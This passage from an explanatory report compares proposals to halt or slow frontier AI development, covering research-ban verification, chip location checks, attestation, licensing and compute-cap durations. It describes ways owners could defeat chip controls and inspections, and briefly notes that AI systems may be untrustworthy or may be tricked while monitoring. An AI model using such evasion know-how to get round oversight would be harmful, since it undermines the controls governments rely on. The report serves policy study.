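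They mention several stronger barriers that they left out of the draft. The two governments could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, put important sites in third countries, or make chips that need regular permission from several governments to keep running. Such chips would lengthen breakout time the most, if they could withstand tampering by a state that owned them.

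Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but could be too short to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They admit that the agreement may not last long enough. Leaders who suspected a covert project might have to choose between letting it continue and abandoning the agreement to build a superintelligence first.

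### Whether anyone could verify a research ban

Scher's 2026 paper lists 28 ways to check compliance with the ban or support it, some of which are not ready to use. It cites research by Peter Barnett, another co-author of the agreement, on the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of these innovations with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 FLOP. That is half the permitted cluster size and a tenth of the compute at which monitoring begins. Scher knows of no method that could find every such cluster in the world.

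However, small experiments can mislead, so a researcher working in secret who found a promising method on eight chips would still need many more chips to learn whether it worked at scale.

The number of people to watch is also limited. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Governments could interview these people, track their jobs and pay them to do other work, as the United States and others did for Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. Few of the tens of millions of people with basic technical knowledge of AI could advance the frontier.

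The available methods suit known organisations best. Inspectors could work permanently inside former AI companies, as they have in every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI systems could read a company's code and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would still have to make sure that the company had shared all its code and that nobody had tricked the AI systems.

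Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the ways of detecting covert projects. The US securities regulator pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could also offer asylum to informants and their families. A project with hundreds of staff would have trouble keeping them all quiet, but three friends with a few chips might be able to keep their work secret.

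Scher guesses that criminal penalties, stigma and the loss of investment would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, a decline of 3× a year would become 1.12× or less, which would greatly improve the prospects for a long halt. Progress might not slow in proportion to effort, however, because the remaining researchers could include some of the most skilled, and AI systems could do much of their work.

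A ban that only discourages most researchers therefore looks achievable and would still be valuable. A government would find it much harder to prove to a suspicious rival that it has no secret research programme. The two superpowers would probably each have to accept considerable uncertainty about whether the other has one.

### Countries that stay out

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both the United States and China stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, somebody else would reach the current frontier in perhaps a couple of years. The agreement can therefore begin with two countries, but it would soon have to cover others.

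To encourage countries to join, MIRI's draft agreement would give members chips and access to shared computing centres, and would help poorer members with the costs of monitoring. Countries that refused would face trade restrictions, bans on imports of their AI services and possibly sabotage, while their existing chips gradually wore out or became obsolete. To stop researchers from moving abroad to continue banned work, members would offer them funded jobs in safer fields and threaten to arrest those who helped a foreign project.

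This should work on most countries, because those with many advanced chips depend on trade with the United States or China. It has to work very well, though, since the cap applies only to members. A country outside the agreement with 1,000 H100s, worth about $30 million at 2025 prices, could do 1.6 × 10^25 operations in six months. That is 16 times the members' cap, although only about a thirtieth of Grok 4's training compute.

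MIRI concedes that algorithmic progress outside the coalition could eventually cancel its members' advantage in computing power, though it expects this to take a poorly equipped state many years. Such a state would progress slowly without large clusters or new papers from the leading laboratories, but a few leading researchers who brought unpublished methods with them could shorten the delay considerably. Members might also be tempted to move forbidden research to a country without inspectors.

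The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear powers low, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining. The world has survived those exceptions, but MIRI thinks a single superintelligence anywhere could be fatal.

### Models already in circulation

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, many of them open-weight. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't recall copies of the open-weight models, so the agreement tries only to prevent large modifications. Its limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training would restrain companies and anyone else with a registered cluster.

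The draft agreement does less to limit improvements that need little compute. Post-training below the limit can still make a model much more capable, and the agreement doesn't restrict techniques that leave the weights unchanged, such as better prompts. The technical body would watch for prompting methods that made an old model much more capable, but it could do little about any it found.

How serious this is depends on which models are public when the agreement starts. Scher and colleagues thought that those public in 2025 posed no obvious risk of advancing AI research by themselves. Every later public release raises the level of capability that the agreement's parties would have to accept permanently.

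### What would end the halt

Some people who also want to slow AI down object that the agreement has no exit plan. They would prefer governments to take control of AI development and proceed cautiously, using the most capable systems that people can reliably control to speed up safety research. They argue that a ban on AI research would slow alignment work too, and that a 30-year halt would give governments a long time to change their minds.

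Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers should have a multi-year record of solving the problems they set out to solve, and experts should agree that the methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments should also have strong protection against misuse and a single, globally monitored development project. But these conditions are open to debate and appear outside the legal text, and the final decision would need both superpowers' consent.

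The reply on automated safety research is that early AGI systems may be unable to solve the alignment problem quickly, or may not be trustworthy enough to try. More capable systems would have a better chance but would also be more dangerous. The disagreement therefore depends on whether people can still control an AI system capable of the hardest safety research, which no experiment has settled. The agreement doesn't rule out such work, because the council could approve it under the safety exemptions. But it does make caution the default, and if the halt began to fail after ten years, governments could have fewer safety results than a supervised programme might have produced.

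### Acting before AI can do the research

The plan works best if governments adopt it before AI can automate AI research. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the plan as "premised on stopping AI development soon". Until AI can automate that research, inspectors mainly have to prevent the training of new models, but afterwards they must also monitor how people use existing ones, since running them could produce the better algorithms that the research ban is meant to prevent.

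MIRI's suggested route to the agreement is slow. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and voluntary disclosures, then set up secure lines of communication and notify each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate binding limits. This follows the pattern of past arms control, and the early steps would help even if the later ones failed. Meanwhile, though, the compute needed to train a dangerous model would keep falling, and companies would keep working to automate their research.

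By June 2026, Scher expected that AI systems would be doing much of AI research, perhaps all of it, when an agreement took effect. METR has tentatively found that AI assistance accounts for most of the current acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that little time is left. Scher's list of 28 measures therefore includes monitoring model outputs, restricting chips to approved models, and preventing the development and spread of models that can do AI research. People would have less reason to object to constant surveillance of AI systems than of human researchers, but software is easier to copy and hide than people are.

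Inspectors could find capable AI models and restrict their use while the models run only in a few companies' data centres. But if someone released or stole the weights of a model that could do AI research on ordinary hardware, small groups could use it to continue the banned work without recruiting any of the researchers the agreement would monitor.

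## Whether chips can be located and their use controlled

MIRI's draft requires inspectors to find nearly every cluster of more than 16 H100s in member countries. The other plans to track or license chips are less demanding, but they still depend on someone knowing where the large stocks are, and some would build enforcement into the chips themselves. By December 2026 it had become fairly cheap to check remotely that a cooperative owner's chips are in the right country. Finding hidden chips still takes ordinary investigation, and chips that block forbidden training exist only as designs.

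### Timing a chip's reply

GPS is a poor way to check on an owner who may be lying, because GPS signals are easy to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends measuring delays instead. A computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message over the internet and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the message has to go there and back. The chip therefore can't be farther away than

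**maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2**

Suppose an owner says a chip is in Malaysia, and a server in Singapore gets the chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending it a message. Light travels 3,000 kilometres in that time, and the signal has to go there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of Singapore. It can't be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. Signals in glass fibre travel at only two-thirds of the speed of light, so the chip is probably within 1,000 kilometres. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that when several servers each draw such a circle, the chip must lie where all the circles overlap.

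A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because a sixty-millisecond delay could come from a chip in Beijing or from one nearby on a congested network. The method can confirm that a chip is near a server, but not that it is somewhere forbidden. A regulator therefore has to treat a missing or slow reply as a reason to investigate, and needs enough servers for every honest owner to have one nearby.

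Location verification can place a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is precise enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, as export controls require. To check whether chips are still in a particular building, a treaty inspector would need a server on or near the site.

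The cost is small. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates it at under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, about the price of 80 to 400 H100s. But a chip can reply only once it is installed and connected to a network, so the method misses chips that smugglers divert on the way to the buyer. To track those, American authorities have used an older technique, hiding tracking devices in shipments they considered at high risk of diversion to China, according to a 2025 Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

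### Attestation and licences

A quick reply is evidence of a chip's location only if that chip sent it, which the server can check through remote attestation. The manufacturer stores a different secret key in each chip and keeps the matching public key. The server sends a random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the server checks the signature against the public key. Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old answer. The chip can also sign a summary of its firmware, so the server can check that the owner hasn't installed an unapproved version.

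H100 chips already support attestation, and researchers have built a rudimentary prototype that combines it with delay measurements. The combination shows which chip replied and roughly where it is, but not what it has been computing or for whom.

Periodic licensing would give a regulator more control than location checks, which can only raise an alarm about a smuggled chip. The regulator would sign a permit for a specific chip, with an expiry date or a maximum number of operations. The chip would check the signature, count its operations and stop when the permit ran out, which would make a smuggled chip useless to the smuggler. At full 16-bit speed, an H100 would use up a permit for 10^21 operations in about 12 days. The owner would then have to satisfy the regulator again to get another.

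| Feature | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Secret key and attestation | In shipped chips, including the H100 |
| Software that estimates location from delays | In use, where the customer installs it |
| Delay checks tied to an H100's attestation | Rudimentary prototype |
| Permits that expire or count operations | Proposed |
| Hardware limits on training compute or on which chips can connect | Proposed |
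| Tamper-resistant processor that enforces changeable rules | Proposed |

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan for a worldwide "pause button" that relies on several of the proposed features. It acknowledges that the features that require hardware changes are the least ready.

### Progress since 2024

In 2024 Aarne and colleagues estimated that robust on-chip mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, which would mean they arrive between 2026 and 2029. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated two to four years for delay-based tracking. It also warned that the H100's protection against reinstalling old firmware is probably too weak, in which case a secure version would need new chips.

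A weaker form of chip tracking arrived despite resistance from the industry. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called a proposed tracking mandate "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the legislation, later said NVIDIA representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests to confirm his account.

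NVIDIA's actions have since made Foster's account more believable. On 30 November 2026, the company said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, but gave no start date for the requirement (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be, and it already covered more than 100,000 GPUs (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*).

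If each of those GPUs were as fast as an H100, they would equal about 6% of the capacity OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The customer also has to install the software and keep it running. NVIDIA can refuse to supply a neocloud that switches the software off, which is a serious threat to a company that needs new chips every year but not to a buyer who wanted only one shipment and has already received it.

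The robust mechanisms that Aarne and colleagues had in mind still exist only as designs. The most ambitious is the "flexHEG", short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, a secure processor that would sit beside the AI chip and enforce whatever rules the parties had agreed on. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how the device could measure its distance from a server and report that it was in a permitted area without revealing where. This might make tracking more acceptable to a government that doesn't want to disclose the locations of its military data centres.

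### How an owner could defeat the controls

On-chip controls have to withstand attacks by whoever has the chip, often with years to study it. If the owner extracts the chip's secret key, another machine can impersonate the chip, but only that chip is compromised. The owner might also find a flaw in the firmware, which is a greater danger to a regime covering millions of chips because the same flaw may be exploitable on every chip of that model.

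Delay measurements can also be manipulated. Avellar and Grunewald note that an owner could slow the replies to obscure a chip's location, or use unusually fast connections to make the chip seem closer to a landmark server than it is. A regulator can guard against fast connections by assuming that every signal travels at the full speed of light, but this makes the location estimate less precise. The precaution fails if somebody takes over the landmark server and falsifies its measurements.

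An owner can also defeat any location check by disconnecting the chip, though the missing response would be suspicious if a register shows that the chip should be online. An expiring permit would still control the use of a disconnected chip, which is the main argument for licensing. But the authority that signs the permits would become an attractive target, since anyone who stole its signing key could license every smuggled chip. A mistake by the authority could also shut down thousands of lawful chips. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) similarly objects that mandatory tracking would create a new vulnerability for attackers to exploit.

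On-chip controls look adequate against smugglers, who mostly want to resell chips at a profit and will avoid chips that are troublesome to unlock. They are much weaker against a large state with its own chip laboratories. New hardware features don't affect chips already in use, and firmware updates work only if owners install them. In an agreement between superpowers, on-chip controls could reduce the number of inspectors needed but probably not replace them.

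### Sending someone to look

Physical inspections can also be fooled. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the men had already shipped the real servers when inspectors came, and showed the inspectors non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment runs. Checking a powered-on chip's attestation would be better still, because a replica has no secret key to sign one.

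In an interview by Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*, CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise explains how he and his colleagues compared inspections with other ways to locate chips. Only physical inspections and delay measurements met all their criteria for accuracy, security, repeatability and verifiability. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios with different assumptions, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay measurements. The researchers would use inspections mainly to follow up suspicious results.

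Avellar and Grunewald also favour a cheaper test that CSET considers not secure enough. A regulator would pick chips at random by serial number and give their owners a day or two to send them to a nearby American embassy or consulate. The main worry is that an owner might send a different chip with a forged number, so staff would have to check more than the label.

Random checks are very likely to expose large diversions of chips but often miss small ones. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and the regulator checks 100 at random. If the owner has sold 500, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is over 99%. If the owner has sold 13, about enough to run a leading open-weight model, the chance is only 12%. The regulator would have to check more than 500 chips to have an even chance of detecting the smaller sale.

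### Chips outside any register

Smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to one estimate that Tavenner cites. Court cases and press investigations have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum for the total. Researchers use statistical models to estimate how much smuggling went undetected. Most of the uncertainty comes from this step, because it depends on an assumption about the undetected share that is very hard to check. The true total is twice the detected amount if half of all smuggling goes undetected, and ten times that amount if 90% does.

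If the 450,000 chips were all as fast as H100s and ran as one cluster at 50% utilisation, they could match Grok 4's training compute in about 26 days. They are presumably scattered among many owners, which makes that impossible for now but also makes them harder to recover. In groups of 16, they would form about 28,000 clusters that MIRI's draft wouldn't require anyone to register.

Chips often pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user, and each sale is a chance to divert them. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report from the American non-profit C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, trade data and company filings to trace routes into China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

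*WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that another large stock, about 600,000 H200s, was in storage in Hong Kong. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but has more memory. These chips aren't necessarily contraband, since Washington had allowed some H200 sales to China. They were in storage because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. The stockpile is still bigger than the estimate for two years of smuggling, and the public learned of it from reporters.

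Most unregistered chips are legal. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, has records of what companies shipped abroad, but these don't show what is in a given building today. Only certain approved foreign data centres have to keep inventories and report them twice a year. Export records also leave out chips that never left the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power. A register like the one MIRI or ControlAI wants would therefore have to start almost from nothing. Smuggled chips would be the difficult part. The big companies know what they own and could be ordered to declare it, so registering their chips is mainly a legal problem.

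### From 100,000 chips to a hundred

An undeclared cluster's size mostly determines how easily inspectors can find it. The power figures below scale Sastry and colleagues' estimate for 20,000 H100s by the number of chips and exclude cooling. The training times assume 50% utilisation at 16-bit precision. The last column is a judgement based partly on the methods Scher and colleagues list for locating chips.

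| H100s on one site | Power | Time to match Grok 4's training compute | Likeliest way to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 125 MW | 4 months | Satellite images, power supply, construction |
| 10,000 | 12.5 MW | 3 years | Power contracts, permits, shipping records |
| 1,000 | 1.25 MW | 32 years | Sales records, informants |
| 100 | 125 kW | 320 years | Sales records, informants |
| 16 | 20 kW | 2,000 years | An informant, or luck |

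The largest sites are conspicuous, but a site with 1,000 chips uses no more power than a warehouse or factory might. Sixteen chips use about as much electricity as two or three home car chargers. Below about 1,000 chips, inspectors therefore depend on records of who bought the chips, and those records are false for smuggled chips.

Missing some clusters is tolerable with current training methods, because the clusters that are hard to find would take decades or centuries to repeat a frontier training run. This protection weakens as better algorithms reduce the compute, and therefore the time, that a run requires. The table also assumes that each cluster is in one place. If the links between sites were good enough, ten sites of 10,000 chips each could train as fast as one site of 100,000, and each would attract a tenth of the attention.

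The International Atomic Energy Agency's early inspections concentrated on declared sites and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency then began to use a wider range of information about each country. An AI agency that checked only registered data centres could likewise miss secret ones.

### What American law can track

As of 5 December 2026, no American law required location checks on exported AI chips in general, but the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. It would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. This was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to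 Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. It lets the department choose among methods, including delay measurements and "periodic" on-site audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an owner who can predict an audit can prepare for it. The Super Micro case suggests this objection is serious, and the department could address it by making the audits unannounced.

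A chip's location is also only part of what a regulator needs to know. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore may be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. It concludes that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale. NVIDIA's software has since made the technical part of that conclusion look too pessimistic, but a chip's location still doesn't show who is using it.

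Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, advanced chips need a licence if they are used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. NVIDIA plans to apply the rule worldwide. The chips can't identify who is renting them, so enforcement depends on cloud companies checking their customers. A Chinese company could rent through a shell company, as smugglers do when they buy chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest having auditors check how much capacity each cloud company supplies and to whom, but rate this as only moderately effective.

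The United States is on its way to knowing which country an exported chip is in and who claims to be renting it. It would still not know what model the customer was training or how many operations had gone into it, and a training cap depends on that information. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the export controls, is also short of money and has outdated technology. The government has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, about the price of 15,000 H100s, but Avellar and Grunewald don't expect even that to be enough.

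### Chips made in China

All these controls depend on the chips coming from a company the US government can give orders to. Huawei has no reason to add American location checks to its chips, and an American register would not include them.

Huawei's output is small for now, and Epoch AI's projections imply that in 2028 it will be about a hundredth of NVIDIA's. Even that can be enough for one dangerous project. If, for illustration, NVIDIA produced the equivalent of 10 million H100s in a year, Huawei would produce the equivalent of 100,000, enough to match Grok 4's training compute in four months. Export controls can therefore keep China's AI industry well behind America's in total computing power while leaving the Chinese government able to run a few very large projects.

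China seems determined to reduce its dependence on American chips, whatever the US sells it. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, find that H200 sales help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term but don't appear to have changed the country's push for its own technology. The Chinese government's reluctance to admit the chips waiting in Hong Kong is consistent with that finding.

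Chipmaking machines give other governments longer-lasting leverage because they need servicing for years after the sale. ASML still expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, a sign that Chinese factories rely heavily on foreign equipment. The MATCH Act, one of the bills attached to the defence bill, would restrict sales of this equipment and require American permission to service restricted machines in China. The bill could delay Chinese chip production considerably, but it also gives China another reason to build its own machines.

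How much Chinese-made chips matter depends on whom a proposal is meant to stop. Terrorists will find few to buy while Huawei can't meet demand at home, but that could change if Huawei began exporting large numbers without controls. A worldwide training cap needs inspectors in Chinese chip factories from the start, which only the Chinese government can allow.

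## How long each set of controls would last

Chip tracking can stop a dangerous project only while the project needs more chips than inspectors are likely to miss. As the compute requirement falls, the project needs fewer chips, so every set of controls would work for only a limited time, whether or not the proposal specifies how long. The table compares the five proposals. "Silent" means the document contains no answer.

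| | Aschenbrenner | ControlAI | Hendrycks and colleagues | Aguirre | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it would stop | China above all, other hostile states, terrorists | Everyone | Terrorists and rogue states; rival superpowers through threats | Everyone | Everyone |
| What it would control | Model weights and research secrets | Training, data centres, applications | Chips, weights, use of deployed models | Training, running speed, autonomous general systems | Training, chips, research |
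| Numerical limit | No cap | Licence above 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s | No cap | Caps of 10^27 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP/s | Cap of 10^24 FLOP; 16 H100s without monitoring |
| Who may change the limit | Not applicable | Each country's regulator | Not applicable | An international agency | The technical body's director for 30 days, then the US and China jointly |
| Intended duration | A lead of about two years | 20 years | Some years for the standoff; no end date for chip controls | Silent on a date | Unlimited, perhaps decades |
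| Assumption about falling costs | Methods improve about 3× a year | Silent on the rate | Considers lower compute needs only for AI-assisted inspection | Caps will need tightening and may become irrelevant | 3× a year unless governments restrict research |

The lack of a stated rate of improvement in methods matters most for ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*, because it is the only one of the five to name a fixed period, "at least 20 years". In the Future of Life Institute interview, lead author Miotti estimated that superintelligence was three to 15 years away. He chose 15 for the case in which larger training runs stop producing gains, because he expected better algorithms to keep producing them. The halt would have to last at least five years longer than his slowest estimate.

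In *How to not build AGI*, part of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre writes that if the amount of computation stopped mattering much, regulators would have to judge each system by its risks or capabilities. He still thinks training caps are worthwhile because they would gain time.

### A thousandfold margin

Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need, so the figures here are illustrative. If it would take 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP leaves a factor-of-1,000 margin. By the duration rule, that margin lasts 6.3 years if the requirement falls 3× a year.

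| Limit | Margin | Falling 10× a year | Falling 3× a year | Falling 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's cap, 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 | 3.0 years | 6.3 years | 17 years |
| ControlAI's licence threshold, 10^25 FLOP | 100 | 2.0 years | 4.2 years | 11 years |
| Aguirre's cap, 10^27 FLOP | 1 | None | None | None |

The true requirement is probably higher, since GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 FLOP and is not a superintelligence. Each tenfold increase in the requirement adds 1.0, 2.1 or 5.7 years to every row, depending on the rate. If a superintelligence needs 10^28 FLOP, then at 3× a year Aguirre's cap lasts about two years and MIRI's lasts more than eight.

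A margin of 1,000 lasts 20 years only if the requirement falls by less than about 1.41× a year. That is slower than the whole range Ho and colleagues considered likely and Gundlach and colleagues' 2.1×. If the requirement falls by 3× a year, a 20-year halt needs a starting margin of about 3.5 billion, which means a cap of 2.9 × 10^17 FLOP. One H100 can perform that much computation in about five minutes.

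Limits on hardware would become ineffective sooner. If efficiency improves 3× a year, then to give the same protection, MIRI's monitoring limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Based on MIRI's comparison of H100s with consumer hardware, the limit would have to cover home computers after roughly three and a half to four and a half years.

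Neither Aschenbrenner nor Hendrycks and colleagues set a training cap, so the margin in their plans is the ratio of the compute a dangerous project needs to the compute a rival or terrorist group has. If that ratio shrinks threefold each year, a group with a thousandth of the compute it needs would be held back for the same 6.3 years, provided it can't steal or download a model in the meantime.

### What the calculation leaves out

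Some amount of computation must be necessary, so the requirement can't fall forever, as the rule assumes it can. A halt would become much easier to maintain once methods approached that minimum. Nobody knows where the minimum is, but MIRI's comparison with human learning suggests that it may be far below the computation used in current training runs.

The rule also assumes a steady decline, but a single invention could use up years of margin at once. One contributor to the forum discussion *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that sudden improvements that work with far less compute than the frontier uses have been rare. That is reassuring for a short halt but much less so for a long one. If such an invention had a 5% chance of appearing each year, the chance of at least one would be 26% over six years and 64% over twenty.

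Released weights can reduce the margin to nothing, because nobody has to train a model that is already public.

Finally, the rule applies only to training. A model trained below the cap may do dangerous work if its owner runs it for long enough. Scher and colleagues see early signs of this in OpenAI's reasoning models. They think their agreement would probably suffice if governments adopted it soon but could become inadequate if governments waited. Of the five proposals, only Aguirre's sets a numerical limit on how fast a system may run.

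All of these omitted factors except the physical minimum would shorten the time a cap lasts, so the table's figures are better read as optimistic estimates for each rate than as averages.

### A decade's slowdown: the July 2026 plan

A newer proposal assumes that controls will eventually fail. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit, published *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, which recommends a way for the American and Chinese governments to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group became known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Axios' *First look* reports that the six authors of *Plan A* include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen. Larsen said the aim was to spread development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

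Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, describes a plan in which the two governments would send inspectors to chip factories, trace existing chips, and move them into data centres that each side could audit. By the plan's estimate, the search would find 98.5% of the chips. Companies would keep training models for sale, but only up to a capability ceiling that both governments would raise together. In the mid-2030s, the governments would hold the ceiling at about the level of the most brilliant people. Very large numbers of these systems would then work on alignment inside guarded data centres until experts trusted the results.

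Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons for finishing within a decade or two. Agreements between rivals tend to break down. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The hidden 1.5% of chips could also produce a superintelligence after somewhat more than a decade. If a university laboratory's hardware became enough to train a dangerous model, neither government could trust the other's declarations, because anyone could be hiding a few machines. A long delay would also prolong dangers that safe AI might reduce, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

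The estimate for hidden chips looks generous. A project with 1.5% of a country's chips has about a 67th of its computing power. If the computing power needed for a given result falls by 3× a year, the duration rule implies that the project could match what the whole stock can do today after 3.8 years. For that to take ten years, the requirement would have to fall by only about 1.5× a year. The project would need longer if superintelligence took more compute than the whole stock now provides, or if its researchers fell behind. The plan also tries to slow the decline by getting most progress from additional chips rather than new algorithms. Still, *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that there was disagreement about hidden projects during the writing and that substantial uncertainty remains.

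More chips would also make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that total computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would run 25 times faster than without the plan, and in 2040 about 600 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 or less than a day in 2040.

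Forethought leans towards halting the building of chips and factories while letting capabilities rise slowly through better software. Governments could start adding chips later, but they would find it very hard to destroy valuable data centres they had already built. However, better software reduces the compute that hidden projects need, so Forethought suggests favouring methods that work only at large scale or only on the hardware of authorised projects. Holding back algorithms is safer if the main danger is a secret project, while holding back chips is safer if it is an open breakdown of the agreement.

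Another response, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan explains how to make all computing visible to both governments but has no procedures for making decisions. This gap is serious because the plan relies on a moving ceiling. Washington and Beijing would have to agree on every increase, and each would have reasons to want the next one sooner or later than its rival.

The plan would require less economic sacrifice than a halt. Rodriguez and Cox write in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the economy would still roughly double every year and that only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. Supporters of a long halt could argue that such a large change would put great strain on the agreement.

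### Lower limits and home computers

The simplest way to keep a training cap effective is to lower it as the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. At first this would affect a few large companies, but eventually the cap would cover computers in people's homes, which Scher and colleagues reject.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that worries about home computers are premature. Ordinary chips are badly suited to joint training because they have little memory and slow links between them. The largest successful training run spread across many sites reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it still used specialised AI chips. *AI 2040* estimates that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which no government could enlist in secret.

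Under the plan, governments would limit production of consumer hardware with tradable permits, or require chips that can't train AI, if output seemed likely to reach about twice its current level. At present growth rates, output would reach that level in the mid-2030s. People could still buy laptops without a licence, but they might pay more for them.

This answer is good for a model that needs today's frontier compute, but it gets weaker as the requirement falls. If algorithms became 3× more efficient each year, the same model would need about 1/59,000 of the compute after ten years. The share of devices needed would fall from 5% to 10% to roughly one in a million, or several thousand machines worldwide. A criminal group could take over that many with malware, although slow connections would still make them hard to use together. The answer therefore depends on how well the plan slows algorithmic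 progress.

It would be difficult to redesign chips to block AI training without slowing other work, because training uses much of the same arithmetic as drawing a game's graphics or simulating a molecule. Chips could instead check what their owners are doing, but *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* warns that governments tend to extend such powers beyond their original purpose. For example, police may adopt facial recognition to find missing children and end up using it for mass surveillance. A government with effective controls in every chip could shut down any computing it disliked.

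Astral Codex Ten compares the plan's rules for data centres to those for the sedative Xanax, which require manufacturers and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. The drug remains cheap, though doctors and patients have to do a lot of paperwork. Astral Codex Ten guesses that the chip industry would move from the middle of the range of regulatory burdens to about the 95th percentile.

Lowering the limits is worthwhile for the first few years, but the case for it becomes much weaker once regulators have to regulate computers in people's homes. Each tenfold reduction gains no more time than the last, but by then it would affect hundreds of millions of people instead of a few hundred companies.

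### Banning research or keeping it secret

A research ban slows the decline, so every margin lasts longer. To make a thousandfold margin last 20 years, a ban would have to slow a decline of 3× a year to 1.41×. That means preventing about 69% of progress, measured on the logarithmic scale that determines how long a margin lasts. If the decline would otherwise be 10× a year, the ban would have to prevent 85%. Scher guesses that penalties and stigma could cut research effort by 90% or more, which would be enough in either case if progress fell in proportion to effort.

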